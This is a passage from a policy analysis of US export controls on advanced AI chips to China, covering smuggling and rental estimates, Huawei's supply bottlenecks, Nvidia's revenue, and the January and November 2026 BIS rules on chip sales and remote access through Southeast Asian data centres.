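Some exporters were also unsure whether the 2023 headquarters requirement still applied to the strongest chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed that part of the requirement, and in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later, on 31 May 2026, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the headquarters requirement still applied. New sales to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia still needed a licence, but BIS let genuine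 data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

### Has China fallen behind?

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But developers have reason to say this even if it isn't true, because a shortage makes their results look more impressive. Prices are better evidence. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and few buyers would pay that if legal or Chinese alternatives were as good.

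DeepSeek's own record is harder to interpret. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 was competitive with leading American models. The hawks see this as confirmation that the 2022 test let through chips good enough for serious training, while sceptics argue that clever engineering can make up for worse hardware, since DeepSeek wrote software to get around the slow links. Both can be right, but V3 provides little evidence about the 2023 test, which would have blocked those chips.

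In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and Patel and colleagues write that many American startups rely on the Chinese models. If the aim was to keep China years behind, the controls have failed so far. But nobody knows how far ahead Chinese developers would be with unlimited chips. Their progress is also poor evidence that they can do without American hardware. The Information's sources said DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

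### Huawei's chips

The industry had predicted that the limits would create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei, the largest of them, has grown. SemiAnalysis put its output of Ascend AI chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. But these figures overstate the output of China's own factories, because Huawei drew on a stock of more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC in Taiwan.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2030, but it expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's because Huawei cannot use the most advanced manufacturing processes.

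Even so, there are signs that Chinese chips are replacing American ones. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt data center using only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. Z.ai is on the US blacklist, so it had more reason than most to avoid American suppliers.

So far this favours the supporters of controls, since Chinese chips have replaced only a small part of what Nvidia could have supplied. However, the limits on AI chips explain little of Huawei's weakness. Its bottlenecks are memory and manufacturing, which the United States restricts under other rules. The same bottlenecks weaken the industry's argument that selling more American chips would slow Huawei down. Huawei can't get enough memory to meet demand, so losing some customers would not reduce its output much.

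### What Nvidia lost

Nvidia's revenue from China initially kept growing after the October 2023 rule. Nvidia's annual reports show revenue from China, including Hong Kong, of $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023, $10.3 billion in the next year and $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent over that period because sales elsewhere grew faster.

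The real break came with the H20 licence requirement in 2025. In November 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the coming quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company had doubled its quarterly revenue in a year and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in three months. With that much spare cash, Nvidia does not face the shortage of research money that was the industry's central fear in 2023.

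The AI boom may be hiding a loss from the chip limits that will hurt when demand slows, and smaller American chip firms are less able than Nvidia to absorb it. Nvidia also depends on China more than its reported figures show, because they don't count sales to Southeast Asian companies that smuggle servers to China or rent them to Chinese customers as direct sales to China.

### The January 2026 rule

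In January 2026 the government instead opened a legal route for chips far stronger than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, is well within them. BIS had now added memory bandwidth to its criteria, but it set the limit above the H20's bandwidth.

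An exporter has to meet several conditions to get this review:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total computing power shipped to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers in the same product.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.
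- The buyer must screen its customers and keep out military users. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a licence. Oddly, BIS now reviews an H200 sale to a company in Shanghai case by case, but still presumes denial if the same company wants the chip for its subsidiary in Singapore. This is probably because BIS wants chips to leave from the United States, where a laboratory can check them, and to go to a known site.

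IFP, a Washington think tank, cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s by January, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. It also calculated that each exported H200 displaces production of newer B200s with 1.7 times as much computing power, which is the kind of trade-off the supply conditions are meant to prevent.

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the government announced the change in December 2025. That is 2 percent of the reported orders, and less than a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025 alone. The change has so far produced neither the large influx of chips that hawks feared nor the revenue that the industry hoped for. Weak demand is an unlikely explanation, given the number of orders. The American conditions probably held back some sales,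 and Beijing may have held back others, as it did with the H20.

### Limiting the cluster instead of the chip

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also asked for comments on exempting products whose hardware prevented their use in training large models. This would let China buy strong chips that could not work together in large numbers. In the bureau's example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely within a group, but the hardware would cap communication with anything outside the group at 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, and a tamper-proof part of the chip would hold the key.

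The idea relies on the fact that training a model across several such groups requires sending far more data than delivering its answers to users. If the groups train a model with 100 billion parameters together, they have to share a correction for every parameter after each step, which comes to 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending that much at 1 gigabyte per second takes over three minutes, when a training step might otherwise take seconds. Text needs only a few bytes per token, so the same connection could carry answers to a huge number of users.

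The scheme would not stop everything, because a group of 256 powerful chips is enough to train many of the specialised models that CNAS's experts described, including some with military uses. Developers could also use training methods in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before sharing results. The scheme also depends on the lock withstanding attempts to break it by the chips' owners, who would have strong reasons to try.

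BIS asked how hard such a design would be to circumvent, what it would cost and whether anyone would buy it. The Semiconductor Industry Association was wary of the idea, and BIS did not use it when it made H200 exports possible in January 2026. Exporters must report a chip's link speed, but the rule does not limit it. BIS relies on laboratory tests and on what buyers disclose about their customers.

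## Should renting chips be controlled like buying them?

The October 2023 rule did not limit the renting of chips. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security expressed concern that China might use infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting of computing power over a network, to undermine the controls, but it only asked for comments. In section D, it first asked what further regulation might cover customers who use IaaS to develop "large dual-use AI foundation models with potential capabilities of concern", and how a provider would recognise such customers. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, and a dual-use one has both civilian and military applications.

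CSET (2024) pointed out in its comments that BIS had two separate aims. It wanted to keep Chinese companies from using controlled chips outside China and to monitor the development of dangerous models by anyone, including American and British companies. Most of the later argument has been about Chinese customers.

### Why renting was not an export

BIS could not simply extend its chip controls to renting, because its regulations cover goods, software and technology, and it regards rented computing power as a service. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a letter explaining how it interprets its regulations. It reaffirmed the position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also said that no export occurs when foreigners use software on an American server, as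 long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A 2011 opinion dealt with cloud computing and deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. BIS treats the customer, not the provider, as the exporter of any data that leaves the data centre.

BIS did have one power that covers services. Its "U.S. persons" controls bar American citizens, residents and companies from supporting certain activities anywhere in the world, such as developing nuclear weapons. BIS could have extended these controls to cover renting advanced chips to Chinese customers. But the controls don't bind foreign companies, and CSET warned that a foreign provider could legally avoid them by taking Americans off its China sales team.

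### The advice BIS received

CSET recommended against stopping American cloud providers from serving Chinese customers. It was more worried about Chinese developers renting chips in data centres that Chinese cloud companies run abroad, because developers would trust those companies more with their data. BIS had already restricted these companies' access to chips in 2023 by requiring a licence for chip sales to companies headquartered in China.

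CSET also thought the problem was still small. It had found little public evidence that developers in China were training advanced models on foreign clouds, and China's Data Security Law requires a government review before companies send "important data" abroad. Companies that work for the Chinese military would probably avoid foreign clouds for fear of exposing secrets. But CSET expected demand to grow if foreign data centres pulled further ahead of Chinese ones, because training abroad would become cheaper and faster.

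CSET thought the main drawback of restricting rentals would be lost business for American providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world cloud market in early 2023, but foreign rivals could buy the same chips. Yotta, an Indian company, had ordered 16,000 H100s and planned to order as many again, and sales to India needed no licence. CSET also warned that Chinese developers who could not rent American chips would buy more Chinese ones, and that the United States would lose a source of information about Chinese AI. It suggested that BIS could instead require providers to report how much Chinese customers used controlled chips.

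The software industry's main trade association, SIIA, objected on practical grounds. In its *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024), SIIA said that providers generally cannot see what their customers are computing because the customers' data is encrypted, and that customers treat their training data and methods as trade secrets. It argued that BIS would learn little by making providers report on customers' models, and would drive customers to foreign providers. SIIA wanted any reporting duty to fall on the customer. If BIS did regulate providers, SIIA wanted it to publish a complete list of restricted customers and apply the same rules to American and foreign companies.

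Cloud providers know how many chips each customer uses, because they need this for billing, even when encryption hides what the customer is computing. CSET therefore thought a threshold of computing power was the best available way to spot large-model training, though an imperfect one. A low threshold would flag more models than officials could review, while a high one would miss smaller models that were still dangerous. Developers could also split their work between providers. Judging whether a model is dangerous is harder, since some capabilities appear only late in training or in tests afterwards. CSET noted that BIS could avoid this judgement by treating all large models alike and looking at who the customer is.

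Hawks argued that if the government won't let a company buy a chip because of what the company might train on it, it makes little sense to let the company rent the same chip. Before BIS released the 2023 rule, Gallagher and McCaul had asked for a licence requirement for cloud computing. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, later told Congress that remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls.

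Renting chips is less dangerous than buying them in one respect, because a provider can cut off a customer's access, whereas the US government can't remotely disable a chip in China. This matters most when customers need chips continuously to run a model. It matters less for training, because the customer can download the finished model and keep it after the lease ends.

### How much Chinese companies rented

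CSET was right that the problem might grow. By 2026 Chinese companies were renting advanced chips across South-east Asia, though reliable totals are hard to find. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, but the estimate does not separate the two.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in the region, gives some idea of the scale of chip rental. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If Megaspeed spent all of this on eight-chip servers at about $400,000 each, it would have bought around 240,000 chips, though some of them may have gone to China. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report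 that Speedmatrix, a company connected to Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

Megaspeed's business also exposes a gap in CSET's reasoning. The headquarters requirement restricted sales to Chinese cloud companies, but it didn't cover a Singapore company unless its ultimate parent was Chinese. A Singapore company without a Chinese parent could buy chips and rent them to the same customers BIS was trying to keep from using them. But CSET was right to doubt that controlling American providers, the easiest remedy for BIS to use in 2024, would work, because such a control would probably not have reached Megaspeed.

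CSET's worry about Chinese chipmakers looks less serious while Huawei is short of memory chips. The argument about losing information applies mainly to American cloud providers, because foreign providers had no general duty to tell the US government about their customers.

### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with cyber attacks. The government would have learned who was renting chips, but most of those customers could still have rented them.

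The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further by sorting countries into licensing tiers and controlling the weights, or parameters, of some models. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and allied governments.

Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would remove the legal difficulty by extending export controls to remote access. The House has passed it, but ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report of 16 November, mentions no Senate vote.

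### The November 2026 rule

BIS acted before Congress did. Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 without prior public comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change. The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules use "AI", following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.

The Megaspeed affair had put pressure on the government. Megaspeed was suspected of diverting chips to China, which was already illegal, but it also rented chips located in third countries to Chinese companies, which the rules generally allowed. The November rule targets such rentals. ABC News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, and that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.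 According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

The rule gets around the old advisory opinions by controlling the chip's end use instead of the rental. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports a covered chip, or transfers it abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre serving companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country in group D:5. The requirement applies only if the data centre will give those companies access to a "significant" amount of computing power. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence for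 the change of use, even though the chips do not move.

"Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate TPP. Each H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which draw about one megawatt including their share of the servers' power. The H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the limit. A developer could therefore train a similar model on rented chips without crossing the limit, but it would take about 2.7 times as long.

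The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over several connected buildings. The customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, which is the kind of evasion CSET had foreseen. This arrangement would work poorly for training one large model, because the separate groups of chips would have to exchange so much data, but much better for running finished models, which the rule also aims to restrict.

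BIS will review applications case by case. It still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to buy an H200 for its subsidiary in Singapore, so the company has a better chance of renting a powerful chip there than of buying one.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption protects a large amount of ordinary business, but SIIA's objection also applies here, because recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, and a provider that cannot see a customer's work may have to rely on the customer's description of it.

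Providers also have to investigate who owns their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from a D:5 country or Macau. In 2024, SIIA had asked BIS to count only majority ownership when deciding where a company has its headquarters. It warned that companies with several owners or a foreign holding company would be hard to classify.

The rule does not seem to cover renting chips located in the United States. Its licence requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, and a chip in a Virginia data centre may never leave the country. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

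### Existing data centres and the five added countries

Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", which could prevent them from buying more chips.

The rule's account of earlier law is also disputed. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators can point to advisory opinions going back to 2009, and Wiley Rein says that US export controls did not bar such access before this rule. The dispute could affect whether operators face penalties for access they have already provided.

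BIS added Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries to the licence requirement because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert chips. Sellers need a licence to supply a data centre in these countries even if it has no Chinese customers. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting requirements.

SIIA had feared that controls would put American cloud companies at a disadvantage. In these five countries, the exemption gives them an advantage over local competitors, which need a licence for the same chips. But American companies still need a licence to use the chips for Chinese customers above the limit.

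### How companies and governments reacted

Nvidia began limiting its customers' business with China before the rule appeared. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, and quoted one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business".

Nvidia's revenue test is a poor guide to compliance with the new rule. A large provider could earn only a tenth of its revenue from Chinese customers and still rent them far more than 760 H100s. After BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

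The rule does not meet all the hawks' demands. Senators have proposed giving Congress a say over licences for chip sales to China, tracking chips after export, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on supplies to Chinese chipmakers.

Malaysia's government chose to cooperate. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data-centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia also asked Washington to clarify the requirements and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). BIS had threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports, which gave Malaysia reason to be careful. On 24 November the United States blacklisted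 Megaspeed and six related companies, and Malaysia moved to tell operators not to host or serve them.

The rule puts a large industry at risk. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had not left but had become more selective, and that projects that depend on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding.

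An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project was gloomier, saying that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, and it probably overstates the lost business. The manager also said that operators may have signed large electricity contracts to lock in prices before they had customers, and reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. Some of the capacity now in doubt might therefore have gone unrented even without the rule.
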